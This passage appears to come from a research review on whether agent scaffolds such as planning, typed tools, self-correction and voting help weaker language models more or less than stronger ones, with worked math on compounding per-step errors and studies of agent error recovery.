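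Differences between scaffolds are also more likely to show up in their data. A specialist scaffold mostly appears on the one benchmark it was designed for, so its estimated effect includes how well it fits that benchmark. Shi and colleagues instead averaged four general-purpose scaffolds over many benchmarks, so a scaffold's gains on some benchmarks can cancel its losses on others.

The result also depends on which models are compared. A study that includes both GPT-5-nano and Claude Opus 4.6 will find large differences between models almost regardless of what the scaffolds do. In Wang and colleagues' patient-history tasks, changing the scaffold produced less variance than changing the model when all five models were included (0.64 times as much), but more when only the three main models were included (1.45 times as much).

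So there is no general answer to whether the model or the scaffold matters more, and an answer would not show whether weak models gain less. The interaction between the two, meaning how much a scaffold's effect depends on the model, is more relevant. Wang and colleagues ran every model in every scaffold three times, so they could separate this interaction from chance. It accounted for 12% of the variation, as much as the scaffolds' average effect, while differences between repeated runs accounted for 18%.

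Even this doesn't reveal who gained. The table compares two of the scaffolds, ZeroClaw and Claude Code, for the three main models.

| Model | Patient histories, ZeroClaw → Claude Code | Browser tasks, ZeroClaw → Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 49% → 78% | 3% → 10% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 36% → 80% | 0% → 26% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 67% → 86% | 32% → 47% |

Qwen scored highest on both kinds of task in all five scaffolds, so it is reasonable to call it the strongest of the three models here. It gained the least on patient histories, but on browser tasks it gained more than Gemma and less than GPT-OSS. The stronger models here didn't consistently gain more or less than the weaker ones.

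Many of the differences between scaffolds came mainly from how often they produced an answer, rather than how good the answers were. On patient histories and clinical calculations, Wang and colleagues compared scores on just the questions that a model had answered in every scaffold. For eight of the ten combinations of model and task type, the best and worst scaffolds differed by only 2 to 6 points on these questions, but the share of runs that produced any answer differed by up to 54 points. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, ZeroClaw hit the one-hour time limit in 50 of 96 calculation runs, while Codex and Claude Code usually answered.

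## Do planning and self-correction help weaker models?

A written plan can keep a weak model from giving up early, though the evidence for this comes from one model. Weaker models have no consistent disadvantage in self-correction when something outside the model reports that an answer is wrong. When a model has to judge its own answer, or write the tests that would reveal an error, weaker models have usually gained less from self-correction than stronger ones, and some have performed much worse with it than without it.

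### A plan that keeps the model working

In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a ReAct loop and separately varied its planning, tool set and context management. They tested three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 (30, 120 and 550 billion parameters) and Mistral-Medium-3.5 (128 billion) on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified and the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1.

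With planning on, the scaffold prompts the model to start any non-trivial task by writing a to-do list, and shows it the current list before every turn. With planning off, the scaffold omits the list, the reminders and the tool for updating the list. The table shows success rates and average cost per task.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified, off → on | Cost | Terminal-Bench 2.1, off → on | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
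| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% → 25.2% | $0.02 → $0.09 | 9.0% → 13.5% | $0.08 → $0.14 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% → 44.0% | $0.25 → $0.34 | 28.1% → 28.1% | $0.38 → $0.28 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% → 65.8% | $3.31 → $2.33 | 46.1% → 44.9% | $2.52 → $2.43 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 69.0% → 68.6% | $4.65 → $3.14 | 39.3% → 37.1% | $3.71 → $2.22 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that planning raises success for weaker models and mainly saves money for stronger ones, about 30% on SWE-bench for each of the two strongest. But only Nemotron-3 30B supports the claim about weaker models. Its 11.6-point gain on SWE-bench is the only statistically significant change in success, and its gain on Terminal-Bench is four tasks. The 120B model is much weaker than Mistral on both benchmarks, yet planning didn't raise its success rate on either.

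Planning helped the 30B model by keeping it from ending its runs so early. Without a plan, its median SWE-bench run lasted 5 turns, and 69% of runs ended before the model had edited anything, mostly while it was still looking for the relevant code. With a plan, the median run lasted 40 turns, and only 28% ended without an edit.

The plan doesn't seem to have made the model better at fixing bugs. Among runs that reached an edit, about 43% succeeded without a plan and 35% with one. The extra runs that reached an edit with a plan may have involved harder issues, so this doesn't show that planning made the edits worse. A reminder to keep going might have worked as well as a to-do list, but the study didn't test one. Planning had the opposite effect on the 120B model, whose share of SWE-bench runs without an edit rose from 16% to 24%.

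The strongest models instead checked their work too much. On SWE-bench, planning cut the median run from 108 turns to 74 for the 550B model and from 68 to 53 for Mistral, mostly because they made fewer checks after an edit. Success rates hardly changed, so most of the checks they skipped were probably redundant.

This kind of plan requires little from the model because the model can rewrite it at any turn. By contrast, the planner that hurt Claude Haiku 4.5's performance on GAIA set the whole plan in advance.

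### Typed tools and shell skills

Fan and colleagues also compared a shell-only scaffold with one that added typed tools for reading, searching and editing files. Both scaffolds had planning turned on.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified, shell only → typed tools | Terminal-Bench 2.1, shell only → typed tools |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 10.2% → 25.2% | 3.4% → 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 42.4% → 44.0% | 23.6% → 28.1% |
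| Nemotron-3 550B | 69.4% → 65.8% | 50.6% → 44.9% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 45.4% → 68.6% | 43.8% → 37.1% |

Within the Nemotron family, typed tools helped the smallest model most and hurt the largest. Because the effect changes direction, the pattern holds on any scale used to measure performance. Both the 30B model's gain and the 550B model's loss on SWE-bench were statistically significant.

Without the typed tools, the 30B model kept calling tools that weren't available, probably because it had learned those calls in training. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its shell-only runs ended after such calls, and the average run shrank from 71 turns to 15. The 550B model instead combined several operations in one command or script. With only a shell, it made 32% fewer calls on SWE-bench and cost 53% less, and its largest edit in a run was typically 54 lines instead of 18.

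Mistral doesn't fit the pattern. With typed tools, it had the highest SWE-bench score of the four models, but it also gained the most from them. Without them, a third of its runs ended before it made any edit. On Terminal-Bench, it did better with only a shell. Even when it had every tool there, it used the shell for 72% of its actions. So the benefit of typed tools seems to depend on how a model tends to work on a given kind of task, which its overall ability predicts poorly.

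When a model edited a Python file with the typed tools, the scaffold also checked the file and reported problems such as syntax errors and undefined names. It did not check edits made through the shell, so some of the gain may have come from this feedback rather than from the tools themselves.

Context management helped the stronger models more when the context window was small. With a 32,000-token window and no context management, a run ended when it outgrew the window. Trimming old tool results and summarizing older messages raised the 30B model's SWE-bench score from 9.4% to 21.2%, and the 550B model's from 6.4% to 55.6%. This is another crossover, since the larger model went from slightly behind to far ahead. Context management mostly gives a model more turns, and a more capable model can do more with them. With a 128,000-token window, the gains shrank to 0.4 points for the 30B model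 and 6.0 points for the 550B model.

### Three abilities and a calculation

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Yin Li (2026) divides self-correction into three abilities: detecting that an answer is wrong, locating the error, and repairing it. In the auth.ts example, the failing tests detect the error and their output may help locate it, so the model may only have to repair it. A model that rereads its own patch without running tests has to do all three.

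It may also "repair" something that was already right. Suppose a model gets a share *p* of its answers right at first. A second pass repairs a share *r* of the wrong answers and spoils a share *s* of the right ones. The score then changes by

(1 − *p*)*r* − *ps*.

The second pass helps only if the first term is larger. The numbers below are invented.

| | Right at first | Repaired | Spoiled | Right after the second pass |
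|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 40 of 100 | 15% of 60 = 9 | 10% of 40 = 4 | 45 |
| Strong model | 90 of 100 | 15% of 10 = 1.5 | 10% of 90 = 9 | 82.5 |

Both models are equally good at correcting themselves, but the weak one gains 5 points and the strong one loses 7.5, because the strong model has more right answers to spoil. To break even, the strong model would have to repair wrong answers at nine times the rate at which it spoils right ones. If a reliable test keeps right answers from being replaced with wrong ones, the spoiling rate *s* is zero and a second pass can't lower the score.

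Li, Yang and Ettinger (2024), in *When Hindsight is Not 20/20*, found a similar pattern within a single model, GPT-3.5. The model wrote several candidate answers to each question, criticized each one and then gave a final answer. This lowered accuracy on HotpotQA from 80.3% to 76.2%. Reflection tended to help when most of the candidates were wrong and to hurt when most were right, although on harder questions it still helped at higher shares of correct candidates.

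A low starting score therefore favors the weak model. But a weak model may correct a smaller share of its errors than a strong one, or change a larger share of its right answers to wrong ones.

### When something outside the model marks the answer

In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had a model attempt a task, told it whether it had succeeded, and had it write a note about what went wrong and try again with the note in its prompt. For HotpotQA, they checked the model's answer against the correct one. On 100 questions in a ReAct loop, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 39% to 51%. GPT-3.5 gained the same 12 points, from 26% to 38%, and the older text-davinci-003 gained 25, from 30% to 55%.

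Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, also tested self-correction using the correct answers to stop the model as soon as it was right. GPT-3.5 gained 8.4 points on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and 13.9 on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test. GPT-4 gained only 2.0 and 3.5, but it started at 95.5% on GSM8K, so it had little room to improve there. On HotpotQA, GPT-4 gained 10 points and GPT-3.5 gained 3.

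Gains like these can occur without reflection, because a model that learns its multiple-choice answer was wrong can rule out that option and guess again. *ReflectEvo* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) separated the two effects by letting models retry questions they got wrong, with or without writing a reflection first. The table, calculated from the published scores, shows the share of wrong answers that Llama-3 8B and a Llama-3 model about eight times its size corrected on the second try.

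| Task | 8B, plain retry | 8B, reflection | 8B, reflection after training | Larger model, plain retry | Larger model, reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA (logic) | 12% | 9% | 28% | 38% | 25% |
| MATH | 1% | 2% | 11% | 15% | 13% |
| MBPP (coding) | 22% | 24% | 28% | 14% | 20% |
| BIG-bench (mixed) | 23% | 21% | 53% | 37% | 32% |

With reflection, the larger model corrected a greater share of its errors and gained more percentage points on three of the four tasks, so the advantage weaker models had in *Reflexion* isn't general. But reflection did little for either model before training, and the larger model did better with a plain retry on every task except coding.

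Training the 8B model on its own reflections improved its results on all four tasks, at least with the best of four training methods for each task. It is unclear how much of this gain came from better reflection, because the model also got practice at the tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning on answers, without reflection, raised its first-try score on LogiQA from 30.2% to 46.6%. The best reflection-trained version reached 49.4%, but only with a second try at the questions it had got wrong. After training with one of the methods, a second try at coding added only 1.2 points, compared with 15.6 for a plain retry before training.

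The models retried only their wrong answers, so these results don't count cases where a retry would have made a correct answer wrong. A company that already knew the correct answers wouldn't need the model, but in coding, a good set of tests can show which answers are wrong. With this kind of feedback, weak models don't consistently gain less than strong ones.

A model that is told its answer is wrong must still work out why. Zhou (2026), in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, tried to help Qwen3-8B do this by requiring each reflection to follow a fixed format, with one of five error types and a rule for the next attempt. The software blocked any output that would break the format. On 100 HotpotQA questions, the model scored 38% with the fixed format and 50% when it reflected in free text (p ≈ 0.06).

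In 96 of the 100 first reflections, the model blamed the format of its answer, and in 58 cases it repeated the same formatting error on every attempt. Requiring a tidy diagnosis evidently didn't make it correct. Zhou tested no stronger model, so this weakness may not be specific to small models. Zhou also chose the questions partly by how the free-text version had done on them, so the drop may be larger or smaller on other questions.

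### Tests the model writes itself

For coding tasks, Shinn and colleagues had the model write its own tests, so the feedback it received depended on the quality of those tests. GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, rose from 80% to 91%. StarChat-beta, a much weaker open-weight model, stayed at 26%, averaged over eight trials.

Shinn and colleagues take this as evidence that self-correction emerges only in stronger models. Their HotpotQA results suggest a narrower conclusion, since weaker models improved there when an outside source judged their answers. To write a useful test, a model must know the correct output, which weak models often get wrong.

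Even GPT-4 was sometimes misled by its own tests. On MBPP, about 16% of the solutions that passed them were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval, and Reflexion lowered its MBPP score from 80.1% to 77.1%. On 50 hard Rust programming problems, GPT-4 solved 60% without Reflexion and 68% with it. When it reflected without running any tests, it solved only 52%, because it couldn't tell when to stop and edited solutions that already worked. Each of these results differs from the 60% baseline by only four problems, but both fit the calculation above.

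### When the model judges its own answer

Huang and colleagues repeated their experiment without the correct answers, so whether an answer changed depended only on the model. The table shows accuracy before and after two rounds of self-correction.

| Model | GSM8K | CommonSenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 62.0% → 36.5% | 64.0% → 36.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% → 74.7% | 75.8% → 41.8% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% → 90.0% | 84.0% → 83.0% |
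| GPT-4 | 95.5% → 89.0% | 82.0% → 80.0% |

Every score fell after self-correction. The drops imply that Llama-2 changed at least 41% of its right answers on GSM8K to wrong ones, and GPT-4 at least 7%. Llama-2 started with fewer right answers, but it abandoned them so much more often that it still lost far more points. On CommonSenseQA, both weaker models lost more than 27 points, while both stronger ones lost 2 or less. GPT-3.5 was an exception on GSM8K, where it kept its first answer about three quarters of the time and lost only about a point.

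Prompt wording also mattered more for the weaker model. After one round on GSM8K, Llama-2 scored between 43.5% and 58.0% with three different prompts, while GPT-4-Turbo scored between 88.0% and 91.0%. Asking a model to look for problems may itself suggest that the answer is wrong. The critic prompt in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) tells the model not to assume the answer is either right or wrong, and to flag an error only if it can name a specific mistake.

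Self-criticism looks more useful on tasks without a single right answer. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a model criticize and rewrite its own output up to four times. GPT-4 gained more points than GPT-3.5 on all seven tasks. On writing replies in a conversation, for example, GPT-4 gained 49 points and GPT-3.5 gained 27. Vicuna-13B, a weaker model, often couldn't write its criticism in the required format. Even when the researchers supplied correct feedback, it tended to repeat its old output or invent a conversation.

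On math, Self-Refine added at most 0.2 points for any of the three main models. ChatGPT found nothing wrong with 94% of its solutions. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gains exceeded 5 points, so detection was a large part of the problem. The models also had trouble diagnosing errors. Madaan and colleagues examined 35 failures from math and code optimization. The feedback suggested an unsuitable fix in 61% of them and pointed to the wrong place in 33%. The model received good feedback but carried it out badly in only 6%.

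Some of the gains from Self-Refine may come from a weak first prompt. One of its tasks was to write a sentence containing 20 to 30 given words. When Huang and colleagues made the initial instructions for this task clearer, the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

All of these models are several generations old, and newer ones may be better at noticing errors. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into the reasoning of a range of open-weight models. The models often corrected these errors as they continued, including models without special training in long reasoning. But an inserted error may be easier to notice than a model's own misunderstanding, and the 2026 models in *Finding the Right Fit* still often missed real errors in their final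 checks.

### Do weaker models repair more of their errors?

Yin Li reports that weaker models correct a larger share of their errors than a stronger one, which the paper calls an accuracy-correction paradox. Three models attempted 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. Li then gave each model its own wrong solutions and asked it to check them and correct any errors. The last column, which is not in the paper, shows the share of its right answers a model could change to wrong ones before a second pass stopped helping.

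| Model | Right at first | Wrong at first | Errors detected | Errors repaired | Break-even share spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 332 | 168 | 82% | 45 (27%) | 13.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 352 | 148 | 10% | 43 (29%) | 12.2% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 470 | 30 | 57% | 5 (17%) | 1.1% |

The paradox could easily be due to chance. DeepSeek made only 30 errors, so the 95% interval for its repair rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both other models.

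If the difference is real, it doesn't necessarily mean that weaker models are better at repair. DeepSeek failed only on the problems that were hardest for it, while the other two also failed on many easier ones. Li similarly argues that strong models make fewer but "deeper" errors, such as misreading the problem rather than making an arithmetic mistake. The evidence is limited, because the models classified their own errors. A fairer test would give every model the same wrong solutions to repair.

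The results suggest that a model can fix errors it doesn't detect. Haiku called only 10% of its wrong solutions incorrect when Li asked whether they were correct, but it fixed 29% when asked to check and correct them, perhaps by solving the problem again. In up to three rounds of checking and solving again, GPT-3.5 fixed 68% of its errors, Haiku 61% and DeepSeek 20%.

Li also states that self-generated hints about the error's location hurt all three models. The paper's results show this only for the two weaker models, whose repair rates fell by about half. DeepSeek repaired 8 of its 30 errors with hints and 5 without them.

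Li gave the models only their own wrong solutions, so the study doesn't show how many right answers they would have changed to wrong ones. This also makes GPT-3.5's 82% detection rate hard to interpret, because a model that called every solution wrong would detect 100% of its errors. When Huang and colleagues let GPT-3.5 reconsider every answer on the full GSM8K test set, it changed slightly more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

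## How do small differences in per-step errors become large differences in task success?

An agent has to get many steps right to finish a long task, so a small difference in per-step error rate can become a large difference in success rate. For the same reason, a scaffold that halves every model's per-step error rate can help weak models more on short tasks and strong models more on long ones. Real agents fit this pattern only roughly, because one error can make the next more likely and agents sometimes recover from errors.

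### Fifty steps at 99% and at 95%

Suppose a task has *n* steps, the agent completes each one with probability *p* whatever happened at the others, and any failure ruins the task. The probability of success is then

*S* = *p*ⁿ.

Over 50 steps, an agent that gets 99% of steps right finishes 60.5% of its tasks, while an agent that gets 95% right finishes only 7.7%. The 4-point difference in per-step accuracy becomes a 53-point difference in task success.

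Differentiating the formula gives d*S*/*S* = *n* · d*p*/*p*, so a small relative change in *p* produces a relative change in *S* about *n* times as large. Over 50 steps, raising *p* by 0.1% raises *S* by 5.1%, close to the predicted 5%, but raising *p* by 1% raises *S* by 64% instead of the predicted 50%.

Suppose a scaffold halves both models' per-step error rates, from 5% to 2.5% for the weak model and from 1% to 0.5% for the strong one.

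| Task length | Weak model | Gain in points | Strong model | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 77.4% → 88.1% | +10.7 | 95.1% → 97.5% | +2.4 |
| 50 steps | 7.7% → 28.2% | +20.5 | 60.5% → 77.8% | +17.3 |
| 200 steps | 0.004% → 0.6% | +0.6 | 13.4% → 36.7% | +23.3 |

The weak model gains more on tasks of up to about 56 steps, and the strong model gains more on longer ones. Halving a small per-step error rate raises a success rate of *S* to roughly √*S*, a gain of about √*S* − *S*. This gain is largest when *S* is 25%, which the scaffold raises to 50%, and small when *S* is near 0% or 100%. As tasks get longer, the weak model's *S* falls below 25% first, so its gain starts to shrink while the strong model's is still growing.

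This could partly explain why Hu and colleagues' weaker models gained from OpenCode on bug fixes but not on whole programs. The pattern depends on measuring gains in percentage points, though. Measured as a ratio or in log-odds, the weak model's gain is larger at all three lengths. On the 200-step task, its success rate rises about 180-fold but reaches only 6 in 1,000, so a floor effect hides the gain.

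Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the length of task that a model completes with probability *s*:

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

With *s* at 50%, the weak model can manage about 14 steps and the strong one about 69. The scaffold roughly doubles both, to 27 and 138, so it helps the two models equally in relative terms but adds far more steps for the strong one. Sinha and colleagues use the formula to argue that short benchmarks can make progress look slower than it is, since a model whose per-step accuracy improves from 99% to 99.5% can do tasks twice as long.

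### When the scaffold adds steps of its own

A scaffold can also create new chances to fail, because the model may have to write a plan, brief a subagent or report its results. Suppose the scaffold raises the per-step success rate from *p* to *p*₁ but adds *m* extra steps, each of which succeeds with probability *q* and ruins the task if it fails. The scaffold helps only if

*p*₁ⁿ*q*ᵐ > *p*ⁿ.

When all the error rates are small, this is roughly

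*m*(1 − *q*) < *n*(*p*₁ − *p*).

In other words, the extra steps must cause fewer errors than the scaffold prevents.

Suppose the scaffold from the 50-step example adds ten steps. It prevents an average of 1.25 errors per task for the weak model, so it still helps if each extra step fails less than about 12% of the time. For the strong model it prevents only 0.25 errors, so the limit is 2.5%. The scaffold can therefore add more overhead for the weak model and still help, because that model had more errors to prevent.

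For both models, the limit is about 2.5 times the error rate of an ordinary step without the scaffold. So overhead puts weak models at a disadvantage only if planning and reporting are especially hard for them compared with their ordinary work. Vicuna-13B's trouble with Self-Refine's format is a likely example. The limit is too strict for extra steps that do little harm when they fail, such as writing a to-do list that the model can revise.

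Sinha and colleagues tested one kind of overhead, self-checking, on models keeping a running total over many turns. At each turn, the models were told to recheck the previous total, and recalculate it if necessary, before adding the next number. With these checks, Gemma 3 models that reasoned step by step were more accurate at first, but their context windows filled sooner and their accuracy then fell more sharply. Qwen3 models with thinking enabled hardly improved, and they sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

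### Voting on steps and on whole tasks

Majority voting can also reduce errors. If each of three independent attempts is right with probability *p*, the probability that at least two are right is

3*p*² − 2*p*³.

A majority vote therefore turns 60% into 64.8%, but it turns 40% into 35.2%. The threshold is 50%, above which voting helps and below which it hurts. (This assumes that wrong attempts all give the same answer. If they give different answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes.)

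Success on a long task depends heavily on whether votes are taken on each step or on the finished result. The table shows both methods on the 50-step task, without the scaffold that halves errors.

| | Weak model (95% per step) | Strong model (99% per step) |
|---|---|---|
| No voting | 7.7% | 60.5% |
| Three votes on the finished result | 1.7% | 65.5% |
| Three votes on every step | 69.5% | 98.5% |

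The weak model is far below the threshold on the whole task but far above it on each step. Voting on the finished result therefore lowers its score, while voting on every step raises it by 62 points, compared with 38 for the strong model. That puts the weak model above the strong model's score without voting. Both methods use the same number of votes, but voting on every step requires a task that the scaffold can divide into steps whose answers it can compare.

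Real votes are rarely independent, because a model that misreads a question once will often misread it again. According to *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), if ρ is the correlation between voters' errors, three voters are worth 3/(1 + 2ρ) independent ones, or 1.5 when ρ is 0.5. Letting the voters discuss the question first may make this worse, since debate made the agents in that study more likely to be right or wrong together. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that when errors are correlated, a majority's error rate stays above some limit however many voters there are.

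Correlated errors may explain why voting helped little in Sinha and colleagues' running-total task. They chose each turn's answer by a vote among samples from Gemma 3 12B, with enough samples to match the token use of step-by-step reasoning. Voting improved accuracy only slightly, and much less than reasoning did.

### Errors that lead to more errors

The formula *p*ⁿ assumes that the model is as reliable at step 100 as at step 1. Sinha and colleagues designed the running-total task to test this. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. At every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to the total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, so any error is a failure to carry out simple instructions.

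All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. At a constant success rate of 99% per turn, more than half of the runs would have stayed error-free for 68 turns.

To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100, counting an answer as right if the model added correctly to whatever total it had last given. With no errors in the history, larger models did better, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. With more errors in the history, every model did worse, including the largest. They call this self-conditioning, and suggest it happens because a model trained to continue a text in the most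 likely way will continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes.

Self-conditioning would widen the gap between weak and strong models. A weak model makes more errors early, and each one makes later errors more likely, so its success rate falls faster than *p*ⁿ predicts. A scaffold that prevented or removed those early errors would help it more than the formula suggests.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with thinking on. Their accuracy at turn 100 was unchanged even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because the software removed their earlier reasoning from the prompt, or because their training rewarded right answers instead of likely continuations. Both Starace and Hu et al. turned thinking off, so errors may have led to further errors more often in their experiments than in normal use.

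There are signs of the same problem in tasks more realistic than adding numbers. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs that other researchers had annotated, and looked for agents that kept repeating or building on earlier mistakes. They found this in roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on the shopping task WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. These figures are rough, because whether a step was wrong is often a matter of judgment, and an agent that repeats a mistake may not know what else to do.

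Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine older models on four artificial tasks and found that *p*ⁿ described the decline in success better than two alternatives in 28 of 36 cases. But in long runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. Some of that fall may come from a single early error that made all later answers wrong.

The two studies had different results when the history was shortened. In Sinha and colleagues' task, Gemma 3 12B did better when its prompt contained only the most recent turns, because it saw fewer of its own errors. The task was to keep a running total, which requires only the last answer from the history, and Sinha and colleagues warn that a fixed window suits only tasks like this. In Mittal's tasks, a shortened history made success fall faster as tasks got longer. In most agent work, removing old errors also removes information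 the model may need.

### Does an agent have a half-life?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the compounding formula to METR's results on software tasks. Nobody knows how many steps those tasks have, so Ord measured their length by the time *t* that a person needs. If an agent runs the same risk of failing in each of those minutes, its success rate is

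*S* = 2^(−*t*/*T*),

where *T* is its half-life, which corresponds to METR's time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of doing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of doing a two-day one.

The model also predicts that the longest task an agent completes 80% of the time is about 0.32 times as long as its half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured 15 minutes for the former and 59 minutes for the latter, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise in the data. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes.

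But the ratio is lower than predicted for other models too. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that tasks completed 80% of the time are 4 to 6 times shorter than those completed half the time, while a constant risk of failure would make them only about 3 times shorter. Real success rates therefore fall more gradually with task length than the half-life model predicts.

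A reply to Ord, *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, offers a different explanation that fits the data about as well. In a Bradley–Terry model, a player's chance of winning is their score divided by the sum of both players' scores. If the agent plays against the task, and the task's score is its duration, then a longer task is a stronger opponent, even if it doesn't contain more places to fail. The simplest version predicts a ratio of exactly 0.25.

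The predicted success of weak AI models on long tasks depends on which of these statistical models is used. Suppose a scaffold doubles the length of task that each AI model completes half the time, from 14 to 27 steps for the weak one and from 69 to 138 for the strong one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the weak model's success rate on a 200-step task rises by about 6 percentage points and the strong model's by 15. The strong model still gains more, but the weak model's gain is no longer close to zero.

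In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord abandoned the assumption that the risk of failure stays constant during a task. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a curve that allows the risk to rise or fall, and for every model the risk fell in the best fit. If that is right, an agent that gets through the first hour of a task is less likely to fail in the second hour than it was in the first.

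Ord warned in a footnote to the first paper that a falling curve can also come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failing at each step in half of its tasks and a 10% chance in the other half. It finishes 47% of 20-step tasks. If the risk per step were the same in every task, it would finish 0.47², or 22%, of 40-step tasks, but it finishes 34%. The risk seems to fall even though it is constant within each task, because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy half.

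Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curves alone cannot separate these explanations, and tries to separate them using repeated runs of the same task. With a constant risk, succeeding twice at a task is as hard as succeeding once at an equally difficult task twice as long. If the risk falls as a task goes on, succeeding twice is harder than succeeding once at the longer task. Zhao found no model for which the data showed a falling risk, and found some evidence against a constant or falling risk for five frontier models in the older of METR's two data releases.

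That evidence depends on several assumptions that the data can't confirm, for example that separate runs of a task are independent. It is also weaker in the newer release, where it disappears if we keep only the tasks that METR actually timed people on. Even a clear result could mean either that errors build up during a task or that difficulty grows faster than the time a person needs. Only experiments that vary the length of the same task can distinguish these explanations, as Sinha and colleagues did with their running totals.

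### How often do agents recover?

A recovered error doesn't ruin the task. If an agent errs at a share *e* of its steps and recovers from a share *c* of those errors, the success rate per step in the compounding formula becomes

*p* = 1 − *e*(1 − *c*).

Suppose a weak model makes errors at 5% of steps and recovers from 20% of them, while a strong model makes errors at 1% of steps and recovers from 60%. The weak model then has five times the strong model's error rate, but ten times its rate of unrecovered errors (4% of steps versus 0.4%).

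*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents operating desktop programs and websites recovered from errors. Two language models marked the errors in 1,259 runs, and three researchers checked every one. The agents recovered without help from 55% of their errors on desktop and browser tasks, often within a few steps, and from 33% on a second set of web tasks. So the assumption that any error is fatal is too pessimistic for this kind of work.

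On the desktop tasks, Duan and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5. The model with the most errors, about 1.9 per run, recovered from 46% of them. The other two made about 1.0 and 0.8 errors per run and recovered from 66% and 61%, respectively. This suggests that models that make more errors also recover from a smaller share of them, but three models are too few to establish this, and some models' errors may have been harder to recover from.

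Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, did worse. In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) found that it later corrected only 19% of its wrong steps on two tests of tool use, and corrected all of them in 14% of the runs that contained any. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Duan and colleagues because the tasks were different and a language model judged the errors. METR also found that later models were much better at adapting to mistakes than an early GPT-4, which tended to repeat unsuccessful actions in its failed runs.

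Scaffolds can make it easier to recover from errors. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold that saves the state of the conversation and the environment at regular points. After an error, the agent can return to an earlier point and try again with information from the failed attempt. The paper reports higher success rates with several models and in several scaffolds. A weak model has more errors to undo, so it could gain more from this if someone or something notices the errors.

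### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a scaffold can help a small model on a suitable task. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier tests, leading models working alone rarely got beyond five or six disks, which take at most 63 moves.

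MAKER calls the model separately for each move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the new position, and MAKER passes both to the next call. The prompt leaves out all earlier moves, so the model has few past errors to imitate.

At each move, MAKER keeps sampling answers until one leads every other by *k* votes. If each vote is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes agree, the right answer wins with probability

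1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

As with a simple majority, *p* must be above 50%. The table uses this formula to show what is needed for a 95% chance of completing all the moves.

| Success rate per vote | Lead required | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4 | 4 |
| 95% | 6 | 7 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 42 | 210 |

A model that errs 10% of the time needs only two and a half times as many votes as one that errs 1% of the time, but the number of votes needed rises steeply as the error rate approaches 50%. The required lead in votes grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, which is why a million-move task is feasible.

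Meyerson and colleagues measured several models' error rates on single moves and chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning, because it had the lowest expected cost of the models they could run reliably. The even smaller gpt-4.1-nano was cheaper per token, and o3-mini, a reasoning model, made fewer errors, but both would have cost more overall. An open-weight model, gpt-oss-20B, looked cheaper than gpt-4.1-mini, but its hosting service was less dependable. When a move needed a three-vote lead to be accepted, gpt-4.1-mini completed the puzzle without a mistake.

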